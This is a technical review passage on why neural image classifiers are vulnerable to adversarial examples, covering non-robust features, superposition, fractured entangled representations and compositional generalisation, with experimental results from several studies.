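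Geometry alone therefore does not explain why ordinary training puts the boundary where it does. Daniely and Mehalel proved that networks with random weights already have adversarial examples close to their inputs. Ordinary training rewards correct labels on the training images, but does not directly reward moving the boundary away from those images. The network may get the labels right partly by using patterns that predict the class well but that a small change to the image can reverse.

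## Unstable outputs from features that predict well

A network can have real, organised features and still label an image differently after a tiny change to it. Researchers have proposed two explanations. The features may be genuine patterns in photographs, but too faint for people to notice and easy to reverse. Or the features may share directions in a hidden layer, so that small changes to many of them add up.

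### Faint patterns that predict the label

A very faint pattern can predict a label well if it covers enough pixels. Suppose that in cat photographs each of the 3,072 pixel values is, on average, 0.002 above or below its overall mean, and that dog photographs have the reverse pattern. Other variation between photographs has a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel and is independent across pixels. Nobody could see the pattern, but a classifier that added up all the pixel values, after flipping the sign of those that are lower in cat photographs, would be right about 99% of the time. An attacker could reverse the pattern by changing each pixel by 0.004, or about one grey level.

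Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call such a pattern a useful, non-robust feature. For them, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

and robust if it stays useful after the worst change δ that an attacker is allowed to make:

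average of [minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs, but small adversarial changes to the input can make it unreliable. Ordinary training rewards only prediction, so it doesn't favor ears or tails over any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

### Training on seemingly wrong labels

To test whether ordinary networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered every image in a training set. They picked a new class for each image, made a small adversarial change that caused an ordinary network to assign the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the altered images look like mislabelled photographs. The researchers then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

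In one version they picked the new class at random. In the other, the old class determined the new one, so that, for example, every bird was relabelled "cat" and every cat was relabelled "deer". The table gives the accuracy on normal test photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
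| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed version is the more surprising of the two, because a network that relied on the visible content of its images would learn to label cats "deer" and would get every class wrong. The only link between the label "cat" and real cats is the faint change that made the first network label a picture of a bird "cat". The new network labelled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing, so these changes must contain patterns that also occur in natural photographs of the right class.

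This may also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the altered images, and the architectures that learned more from these images were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the original network.

Another experiment removed the faint patterns from the training data. For each training image, the researchers started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same last-layer activity in an adversarially trained network. The new image kept the features the robust network used, but most other features no longer predicted the label. Networks trained on these images in the ordinary way were accurate on normal test photographs and much harder to fool. Training on images built with an ordinary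 network instead gave good accuracy but almost no robustness. Because only the images had changed, this is good causal evidence that the training data contribute to the instability.

### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* published several comments on these experiments, with replies from the original team. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether visible features had leaked into the altered images. A change towards "cat" might add a trace of ordinary cat features. If the new classes are random, the rest of the image is unrelated to the label, so a classifier could learn from that trace. Goh trained a linear classifier using only ten robust features and tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs. It scored 23.5% after training on the random version, but only 6.8% after training on the fixed version, which is worse than guessing. Visible features therefore explain part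 of the 63.3%, but Goh found no sign that they explain the 43.7%.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. Wallace trained a network partway, to 63.1% test accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images it mislabelled. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% on the normal test set. Wallace concluded that the labels leaked information about the network that produced them, which makes the experiment a kind of distillation.

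*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that the new network learns the first network's features from its wrong labels, as the original account predicts. A half-trained network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that label can learn that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often true. But people can see a green background, so Wallace's result does show that learning from wrong labels doesn't prove the useful features are invisible. The fixed version of the original experiment is better evidence, because its images' visible content always pointed to the wrong class.

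*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) raised the most serious objection by constructing adversarial examples that contain no useful features. The method searches for a change that fools one network but not ten others trained on the same task. It fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the changes worked on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. A network trained on images from the standard attack labelled 23.7% of the test photographs correctly. A network trained on images from the new attack labelled 2.5% correctly and assigned 75.9% to the wrong class that the training labels had paired with their visible content.

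Nakkiran also designed a task with no faint patterns to learn, in which every image is all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But after a ResNet-18 had fitted nearly all of 10,000 training labels, changes of 0.01 could flip its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The instability therefore came from fitting the wrong labels. Fitting wrong labels also increased fragmentation in the networks that Somepalli and colleagues mapped.

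Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so that curing overfitting would not be enough to remove them. They added that changes without useful features failed to fool other networks, which supports their explanation of why standard changes often do.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) retains both kinds of adversarial example, distinguishing attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that non-robust features are widespread in medical data too. These features can also cause errors without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs that adversarially trained networks classify better than ordinary networks do, and attributes the difference to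 non-robust features that mislead the ordinary networks.

The 2019 experiments show that some unstable outputs come from real regularities rather than from noise in a particular training set, and the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses them to make this point in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). The experiments leave open whether these regularities amount to a good representation of cats. *Natural Jammers* also describes an argument from 2023 that non-robust features are useful only when a network learns from labels. If so, they may be little more than shortcuts for one labelling task.

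### Features that share directions

In Ilyas and colleagues' account, a feature is fragile because its pattern in the image is faint, but a feature could also be fragile because of how the network stores it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied small networks that had to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. When the features were often active, the networks gave the most important ones their own perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the networks stored extra features by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition.

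The cost is interference, which means that an active feature also slightly activates any others that overlap with it. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with every direction of length one, then reading the layer along direction vⱼ gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum covers all the other features. If few features are active at once, the sum usually stays small, and a network can remove it by subtracting a constant and applying a ReLU.

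An attacker can make the sum large. For example, a layer with 100 dimensions can store 100 features in perpendicular directions, plus a direction for the class "cat" that lies equally between all of them. The cat direction overlaps each feature by 1/√100, or 0.1. If a photograph without a cat fully activates two of the features, they add 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 to the cat score. Subtracting 0.3 and applying a ReLU reduces this score to zero.

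Now suppose that an attacker starts from an image in which none of the features is active and nudges each one by 0.05. A single nudge adds only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the cat score, but all of them together add

100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5

which is more than the network subtracts. With random signs, the nudges would mostly cancel and typically shift the score by only about 0.05. The hundred deliberate nudges also produce exactly the same activity in this layer as a cat feature at half strength, so no later layer can tell the difference.

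### Varying superposition in small networks

Elhage and colleagues found that their networks' vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. The attacks could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input's length. The researchers hesitated to speculate about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

Two studies from 2025 took up the idea. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, varied superposition by changing the data. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units, with each feature active from 10% to 100% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, apart from a dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Making features rarer also changes the inputs under attack, so the comparison doesn't perfectly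 isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should make the networks look more robust, not less.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, using adversarial training to make the networks more robust while keeping the features equally rare. This reduced superposition. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their lower superposition, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

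Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) changed the network's size instead, in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (first released in October 2025 as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*). Each input in their artificial task lists some evidence for every class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The researchers can therefore recompute the correct answer after any change to the input, and they count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one. The network has to compress the evidence into a few dimensions before it answers. The table shows its accuracy under attack.

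| Size of compressed layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes cannot explain the whole pattern, though having more classes might make a network easier to fool regardless of superposition. Accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions but only 11.1% with eight classes in two. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

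The attacks also had the form that interference predicts. If the matrix W maps the input into the compressed layer and w is the direction along which the network reads a class, the most efficient change to the input is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_target − w_source)

This changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with the difference between the target and the source, even those that seem irrelevant. The similarity between this prediction and the changes a standard attack found was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score about 0.

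Attacks may also transfer between networks because the networks arrange the classes in similar ways. When the evidence for different classes was independent, separately trained networks arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. The rate was 98% when strong correlations in the data led the networks to nearly the same arrangement.

These experiments show causation because the researchers controlled how much the networks had to compress and measured the effect. They are also a counterexample to the idea that an unstable network must lack structure. The networks' features are known, each has a consistent direction, and the networks recover them well from normal inputs. A small, deliberate change can still produce the wrong answer, because the code is efficient for normal inputs but has no protection against unusual combinations. So unstable outputs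 alone are not evidence of whether a network has structure. A network could have both superposition and a fractured entangled representation, a more serious disorder in which a single concept is also split into disconnected pieces.

### Superposition in image classifiers

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real image classifier, so researchers can only estimate how much superposition it has. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet-18 networks that had received different amounts of adversarial training on ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of active features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition.

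They also found that, in the last stage of the network, normal photographs activated an average of 126 of the autoencoder's features, while images from a strong multi-step attack activated 351. One would expect this increase if the attack nudges many features at once. But images from a weaker one-step attack activated only 128, so adversarial images do not always cause a large increase.

The ResNet-18 comparison tests the effects of adversarial training, not whether superposition causes vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network stop using its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less need for superposition. If so, less superposition could be a by-product of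 robustness rather than its cause.

Stevinson and colleagues did control the compression in image classifiers, by adding a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the pixel changes pushed towards each class, and compared this with the overlaps between the class directions in the output layer. They left out the source and target classes because including them would have inflated the match. The CIFAR-10 results below are for attacks that changed each pixel value by up to two grey levels.

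| Dimensions for 10 classes | Average overlap | Correlation with attack | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

With a narrow layer, the overlaps between classes predicted the form of an attack well. For instance, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". Networks with different random seeds developed similar overlaps, and the direction for "cat" was relatively close to the one for "dog", so the overlaps were not arbitrary. In a ResNet-50, the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33 as the layer widened from two dimensions to ten. That network was 94.5% accurate even with two dimensions, so the low accuracy of the narrowest transformer does not explain the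 trend.

The last column gives much weaker support to superposition as an explanation of vulnerability. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten removed most of the overlap but hardly improved accuracy under attack. Of the images that each network originally classified correctly, about 20% survived the attack with two dimensions and 15% with ten. Accuracy on blurred and noisy photographs, however, did fall as the layer narrowed, and Stevinson and colleagues use this contrast to argue that the vulnerability is not just a loss of capacity. But the flat column also means that overlap between the class directions was not needed to make these networks easy to fool. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, likewise describes the evidence from deep networks as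 correlational.

The effect also appeared without an added narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with the usual 384 dimensions on CIFAR-10 and increased the penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between overlaps and attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Strong penalties can therefore compress a network enough for the form of its attacks to follow the overlaps, though the correlation does not measure how often the attacks succeed. At the weakest penalty, which was their standard setting, the overlaps between classes explained very little about the attacks. Features in earlier layers may overlap in ways that matter more, but researchers would need to identify those features before they could measure this.

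## The hypothesis that trained networks are internally disorganised

Features in superposition overlap, but each can still have one consistent direction that the network uses wherever the feature occurs. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose that ordinary training often produces a more serious disorder, in which a network has no single mechanism for a concept. They describe representations with four terms:

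- A representation is fractured if separate parts of the network handle the same concept in different contexts, although one part could serve them all.
- It is entangled if capabilities that should be independent affect each other. In an image generator, for example, the units that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background.
- It is unified if the network has one mechanism for each concept and reuses it wherever the concept applies.
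- It is factored if the network keeps independent concepts apart.

A fractured entangled representation is like a program with slightly different copies of the same calculation in many files. Its opposite, a unified factored representation, is an ideal that real networks may only approach. Kumar and colleagues argue against what they call representational optimism, the assumption that a network's representations improve whenever its performance does.

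### Identical outputs from different mechanisms

Suppose a network has to learn the function 2|x|, which is symmetric around zero. A unified version has one weight for both sides:

f(x) = a · |x|

A fractured version has a separate weight for each side:

g(x) = a · max(0, x) + b · max(0, −x)

If a and b are both 2, f and g give the same output for every x, so we can't distinguish them by their outputs. But raising a to 3 makes f steeper on both sides and g steeper only on the right.

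The two versions also learn differently. If the training examples are all at x = 1, 2 and 3, then a becomes 2 in both, and f correctly outputs 2 at x = −1. In g, those examples have no effect on b, which keeps its random initial value. If that value is 0.3, g outputs 0.3 at x = −1.

This is why Kumar and colleagues predict that the damage shows where training examples are sparse. With plentiful examples, training corrects each piece of a fractured mechanism separately, and the outputs look fine. A unified network can apply a rule it learned elsewhere even where examples are rare, but a fractured one may be unable to. Many inputs between and beyond a classifier's training images lie in these sparse areas, so fracture could explain some of the erratic labels there. However, a unified mechanism is only better if its rule is true. For example, if the correct function were zero for all negative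 x, f would be further off than g.

Kumar and colleagues also expect fractured networks to be worse at learning new tasks and at producing new variations on what they have learned.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

To study organisation separately from performance, researchers need two networks that produce the same outputs by different mechanisms. Kumar and colleagues took one network in each pair from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network draws each picture. For each pixel, it takes the two coordinates and the distance from the centre, and outputs hue, saturation and brightness. Each network draws only one picture, which shows its output for every pixel. Researchers can map the activity of each hidden unit in the same way.

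Visitors to the site saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked. The site then made random changes to the networks that produced those pictures, altering weights or adding units and connections, and displayed the new pictures. People could publish a picture for others to continue breeding. The site set no target, and one line of descent happened to lead to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved skull network into a standard layered form that performs the same computation, because gradient descent failed in all three attempts to reproduce the skull in the original, irregular architecture. They then gave the layered architecture new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match every pixel of a 256 × 256 image of the skull. The trained network's picture looks identical to the evolved network's.

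The hidden-unit maps of the two networks look very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the later layers. The network has only 24 distinct patterns, and different units correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, left-right symmetry appears only at the output layer. The earlier maps show fine, irregular patterns, many of which look nothing like a skull.

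The researchers also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how wide the mouth opened, and another made the skull appear to wink. Most changes kept the skull symmetric. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that had no recognisable meaning. The paper's examples were chosen to show each network at its best, but the researchers also released the full set.

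Networks that draw a butterfly and an apple showed the same contrast. The evolved apple network draws the background, body and stem separately, and changing one weight swings the stem around the top of the apple. In the trained network, a weight that changes the apple's size also changes the stem, and one that changes the background colour also changes the stem's colour.

### Two checks on the result

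Kumar and colleagues also ran two checks on whether the disorder comes from the set-up. In one, they trained standard networks with only ReLU units, because the first set had used an unusual mixture of units, including sine waves and bell curves. The hidden maps of the ReLU skull network contained skull shapes, but with fine, irregular patterns on top that cancelled out before the output.

A layer can encode a feature as a direction across many units, so a tidy representation might look messy in a map of any one unit. For the other check, Kumar and colleagues therefore found the directions along which each layer's activity varied most and mapped those instead. These maps were slightly more organised, but still far less orderly than the evolved network's.

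They also changed groups of weights in random directions, which is equivalent to rotating a layer at random and then changing a single weight. The trained network's picture again became distorted, but the evolved network's picture changed in orderly ways, so mixing weights at random is not enough to cause the distortions. A simple rotation is therefore unlikely to reveal a neat representation in the trained network. The checks don't rule out a more complicated order, and they still depend on people judging pictures by eye.

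### Why the evolved networks might be tidier

Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning matters. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything that looked like a skull, and later networks built on it. Gradient descent instead fitted the finished picture directly, and the pixel error does not reward a network for drawing both sides with one mechanism.

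Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, makes a similar argument about deep networks in general. Networks can fit the same data in many ways, and training usually finds a patchwork solution first. Once predictions are good enough, there is little pressure to unify the patches, and this happens only under certain conditions. The argument extends underspecification from a network's outputs to its mechanisms. Even if the training data determined all the outputs, as they nearly do for the skull, they would not determine how the network computes them.

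The Picbreeder comparison cannot show which difference between the two processes matters. The evolved networks started small and grew, people guided the search, and the weights changed by random mutation. Breeding also favours tolerance to small weight changes, which is the property being tested. If small mutations ruin a picture, visitors find little worth choosing among its descendants, so the surviving lines tend to tolerate mutation. Ordinary gradient descent has no such selection, so some of the contrast may reflect this selection rather than a better representation of skulls in general.

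Kumar and colleagues also cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley that used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no people guiding the search. The evolved networks needed more units and connections than the originals to draw the same pictures. This suggests that pursuing a fixed target may contribute more to disorder than using gradient descent does. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that gradient descent must always produce disorder.

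### Rewarding regular hidden patterns

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tried to produce tidier representations while still using gradient descent. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who helped propose the original hypothesis, were part of the team, so the work is not an independent test of it.

Their method trains a second network alongside the main one. The second network, which they call a unified factored organizer, compresses the main network's hidden activity into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Regular patterns are easier to reconstruct from so little information. The main network is trained to reduce

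task error + λ · reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the pressure towards regularity. It starts at zero so that the main network can begin learning its task. The method also rescales each unit's activity to a standard size, because otherwise the main network could reduce the reconstruction error just by making its activity weaker.

The second network learns only from the parts of the activity that it already reconstructs best. If it learned from all of the activity, it would gradually get better at reconstructing irregular patterns, and there would be less pressure on the main network to change them.

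In one butterfly experiment, the second network had to compress all 65,536 values of each hidden unit's map into two numbers. It also received labels for the unit's layer and type. The main network's maps became more symmetric than those of an ordinarily trained network. In another version, the second network compressed the activity of a whole layer at one pixel, and many of the main network's maps showed the butterfly's overall shape.

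These pictures show that gradient descent can produce more regular patterns, but the results varied with the random seed, and the main examples are successful runs. Both networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than an ordinary network did. The first version also had many units with nearly the same regular map. Regularity alone does not show that a representation is unified, because a unified representation should not need many copies of the same pattern.

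### Learning division sooner

Sheppard and colleagues got a more measurable result with a small transformer that learned division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, numbers start again from zero after 96, and x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 3/2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which is 3 more than 97. The transformer trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems.

Networks often learn this task by grokking, meaning they fit the training examples early but generalise only much later. In one ordinary run, the transformer answered at least 99% of the training problems correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the half it was not trained on stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps, then rose to 99% after about 79,000.

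The researchers ran each version with eight random seeds and recorded the median number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy on the held-out problems. The baseline used only weight decay, a standard method that keeps weights small, and took 98,000 steps. The fastest version with a second network took 8,000, about 12 times fewer. Its second network compressed attention weights, which control how much the transformer draws on each symbol in a problem when processing another. The table compares ways of training the second network. In the first column, it compressed one attention weight's values across many problems. In the second, it compressed all of a layer's relevant attention weights for one problem.

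| Second network | One weight, many problems | Many weights, one problem |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the best-reconstructed parts | 8,000 | 13,000 |
| Trained on everything | 38,000 | 41,000 |
| Random and never trained | 1 of 8 runs succeeded | 33,000 |
| None | 98,000 | 98,000 |

Selective training of the second network clearly helped. But in the second column, even an untrained random network cut the time by two thirds, so part of the benefit comes from forcing the activity through a narrow bottleneck. Compressing the activity of hidden units instead of attention weights made the transformer learn only two to three times sooner than the baseline.

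The 12-fold figure comes from the best of four versions, which the researchers tuned by trial and error. They chose the baseline's weight decay partly because it reliably led to grokking at around 100,000 steps, so the speedup might have been smaller against a baseline tuned for speed. Counting steps also leaves out the extra computation the second network needs. Without weight decay, the fastest version reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, but two of its eight runs had not generalised after four million steps.

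The experiment gives good evidence that pressure towards simple, regular activity can make a network generalise sooner. It is weaker evidence for the original hypothesis, because the researchers did not separately measure how fractured or entangled the transformers were. A bottleneck might help by limiting memorisation, even if the slower transformer was not fractured in Kumar and colleagues' sense.

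### Transformers that separate independent parts

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found the opposite tendency when they trained transformers on artificial data with known parts.

Suppose an observer has to estimate from indirect evidence whether each of two hidden switches is on or off. The observer could track the probabilities of all four combinations, which takes three numbers because the four probabilities sum to one. Tracking each switch's probability of being on takes only two numbers, and loses no information if the switches are independent. For example, if those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, the probability that both are on is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

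Tracking parts separately saves many more dimensions as the number of parts grows. Shai and colleagues generated sequences from five hidden processes, each with a state that takes two numbers to track. Tracking the processes separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. At each step, they combined the five outputs into one of 432 symbols. The transformer had to predict the next symbol, and nothing in the data labelled the five parts.

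They tested three regimes:

- **Independent processes.** The transformer needed 11 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in its activity. A representation of every combination would have needed 135 for the same share.
- **A chain of processes.** Each process depended on the outputs of those before it, but in a way that still allowed separate tracking without loss. The transformer again represented the processes separately.
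- **Noisy symbols.** The researchers replaced some symbols with random ones. An observer cannot tell which symbols are genuine, so uncertainty about one process becomes linked to uncertainty about the others, and separate tracking loses information. At every noise level, the transformer's activity still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred steps. With 20% noise it stayed near that size, and with more noise it later expanded.

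In the first regime, the directions for the five processes also became nearly perpendicular during training. Transformers with 480 dimensions, enough to track every combination, gave similar results. Older recurrent networks also tended to separate the processes, although the larger ones spread their activity over more dimensions.

The noisy regime is the most informative because the transformers separated the parts early, even though this made their predictions worse. So training can favour factored representations, contrary to what the skull network might suggest. Shai and colleagues describe their findings as a reason for representational optimism, in reply to Kumar and colleagues. Their evidence is more precise than maps judged by eye because they calculated the expected dimensions from the known processes.

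But the study tests whether representations are factored more than whether they are unified. Three of the five processes were of the same type, and the dimension counts do not show whether the transformer reused one mechanism for all three or learned three copies. The data were also artificial, with as many examples available as needed, whereas the fracture hypothesis predicts the most damage where examples are sparse.

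The two sets of results may both be right, because the training data differed. The five processes varied separately in the data Shai and colleagues used, which therefore contained evidence that they were separate parts. The skull network was trained on a single picture, which gave no evidence of which features, such as the mouth or eyes, could vary independently. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network to draw two, four or many more skulls to see whether the disorder disappears. Photographs of cats fall between the two cases, since they show many variations but not every combination. Tests on new combinations of attributes examine this intermediate case more directly.

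### Signs of disorder in language models

Kumar and colleagues argue that large models may have the same disorder, but much of their evidence comes from outputs. In three trials of each question, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They conclude that it used different mechanisms to count different objects. GPT-4 answered both questions correctly, but it could have had either one counting mechanism or several that together covered more cases. A model with a single counting mechanism could also fail on the animals if it misread them at an earlier step. The outputs alone do not distinguish between these possibilities.

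Studies of networks' internal mechanisms give more direct support. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a transformer trained on Othello moves. The transformer encoded the state of the board but updated it partly with rules for particular squares. One rule applied only when a player had just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied. A unified network would use one general rule across the whole board.

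Sheppard and colleagues describe mixed evidence from newer models. Researchers have found orderly curved patterns in language models' activity for counting, colours and days of the week, but GPT-5's performance at following instructions fell by 18.3% after changes to the prompts that did not alter their meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that networks may have more unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and more fractured ones elsewhere. This fits the original prediction, but they did not test the idea in language models.

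### The missing link to a classifier's outputs

The skull network outputs a colour rather than a class label. The colour is right at every pixel, and the network's disorder becomes visible only when someone looks inside it or changes its weights. When a classifier labels a blend of two photographs oddly, its weights are fixed and the input is unusual. To attribute the odd label to internal disorder, researchers would need to show that such disorder also affects outputs at new inputs. The skull experiment is poorly suited to showing this because its training data covered the whole picture.

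It does show that a disorganised mechanism can produce correct outputs. Conversely, the small networks with superposition had well-organised features but gave wrong answers after small, deliberate changes to their inputs.

The division experiment comes closest to supplying the missing link. The transformer acts as a classifier because it scores each possible answer. For a long time it answered the training problems correctly but got nearly all the others wrong. Regular hidden patterns formed gradually before its accuracy rose, and encouraging them made it generalise sooner. But every held-out problem has one correct answer, unlike a blend of a cat and a lorry. The researchers also measured regularity with the same reconstruction error that they trained the transformer to reduce, so the measure of organisation was not independent.

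None of these studies, and apparently no others, measured how fractured or entangled an image classifier's representation is and compared that with the labels the classifier gives between its training examples. One obstacle is the lack of a good measure. Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2026 thesis by Kevin Xu that applied total variation, a measure of how much a pattern fluctuates, to networks that draw pictures, but they say that the field needs better measures and that researchers cannot yet reliably distinguish a disorganised representation from a good one with an unfamiliar form.

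A more direct test would be to train image classifiers with and without the second network, match them for accuracy, and count the decision regions on planes between images, using the method of Somepalli and colleagues. Fewer regions in the regularised classifiers would support the hypothesis if an independent measure also showed less fracture. Without that measure, the test could not rule out that the second network had only smoothed the outputs, as layer normalisation limits outputs far from the training data without improving the categories.

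## Tests of compositional structure on unseen combinations

A network that has seen blue things and square things, but never a blue square, can still get both attributes right if it encodes colour and shape separately. A network with a fractured representation might have a mechanism for red squares that does not carry over to blue ones. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) gives training on blue circles and red squares, then testing on blue squares, as the standard example of such a test. A blue square has a correct colour and shape, so getting either wrong is clearly a mistake, whereas an odd label for a blend of a cat and a lorry is hard to interpret because the blend has no correct label.

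### The blue square in two dimensions

Suppose a hidden layer has two units. In one encoding, the first unit represents colour (1 for red, −1 for blue) and the second represents shape (1 for square, −1 for circle). In another, the first unit responds to red squares and the second to blue circles, and each responds at half strength to images with only one of its two attributes.

| Image | Separate directions | One direction per seen pair |
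|---|---|---|
| Red square (seen) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Blue circle (seen) | (−1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Blue square (new) | (−1, 1) | (½, ½) |
| Red circle (new) | (1, −1) | (½, ½) |

With one direction per pair, the blue square and the red circle produce identical activity, so no later layer can tell them apart.

Separate directions for colour and shape distinguish all four kinds of image. But if the training images are only red squares and blue circles, which differ in both attributes, the data do not determine which unit a colour readout should use. Gradient descent tends towards the readout with the widest margin between the classes, which here adds the two units and outputs "red" if the sum is positive. The sum for a blue square is zero, so the readout favours neither colour. Failing this version of the test is therefore weak evidence that the representation mixes colour and shape.

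Adding red circles to the training data solves the problem. The widest-margin readout for colour then uses only the first unit, and the one for shape uses only the second, so the blue square is classified as blue and square. The other encoding needs a third unit, for red circles, to distinguish a blue square from a red circle. With that unit, its widest-margin readouts also label the blue square correctly, but with only a third of the margin they give the nearest training images.

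### What reliable recombination requires

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, generalise this example. They assume a fixed encoder, which turns each image into a list of numbers, and a linear readout for each attribute, trained by gradient descent. There are k attributes with two values each. They then set three conditions:

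- The readouts can express every combination of values.
- Readouts trained on any permitted set of combinations are right about all the others.
- Readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same confidences.

The permitted sets can be defined in two ways. One allows any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, which is just over half. The other allows one starting combination plus k more, each differing from it in a single attribute. For colour and shape, both definitions give sets of three of the four combinations.

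Uselis and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the representation of a combination c must be a sum with one part per attribute:

z(c) = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + uₖ(cₖ)

The changes that different attributes make must also be perpendicular. For any two attributes i and j,

[uᵢ(1) − uᵢ(0)] · [uⱼ(1) − uⱼ(0)] = 0

The proof relies on the readout having the widest possible margin. For its confidences to stay the same whichever permitted set it learned from, every training point must lie exactly on the edge of the margin. Changing an image's shape then does not affect its colour score, and switching its colour always shifts the representation by the same amount. Conversely, any representation with this structure meets all three conditions.

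Even when a layer's activity is the sum of a colour part and a shape part, a readout can fail on an unseen combination. Suppose that, in the two-unit layer, changing a circle into a square moves the activity by (2, 2) instead of (0, 2), while changing blue to red still moves it by (2, 0). The red square is then at (2, 1), the red circle at (0, −1), the blue circle at (−2, −1) and the blue square at (0, 1). A colour readout trained on the first three puts its boundary where the first unit equals −1. The blue square's first unit is 0, so the readout labels it red. A readout that subtracts the second unit from the first could classify all four combinations correctly by colour, but training without blue squares does not find it.

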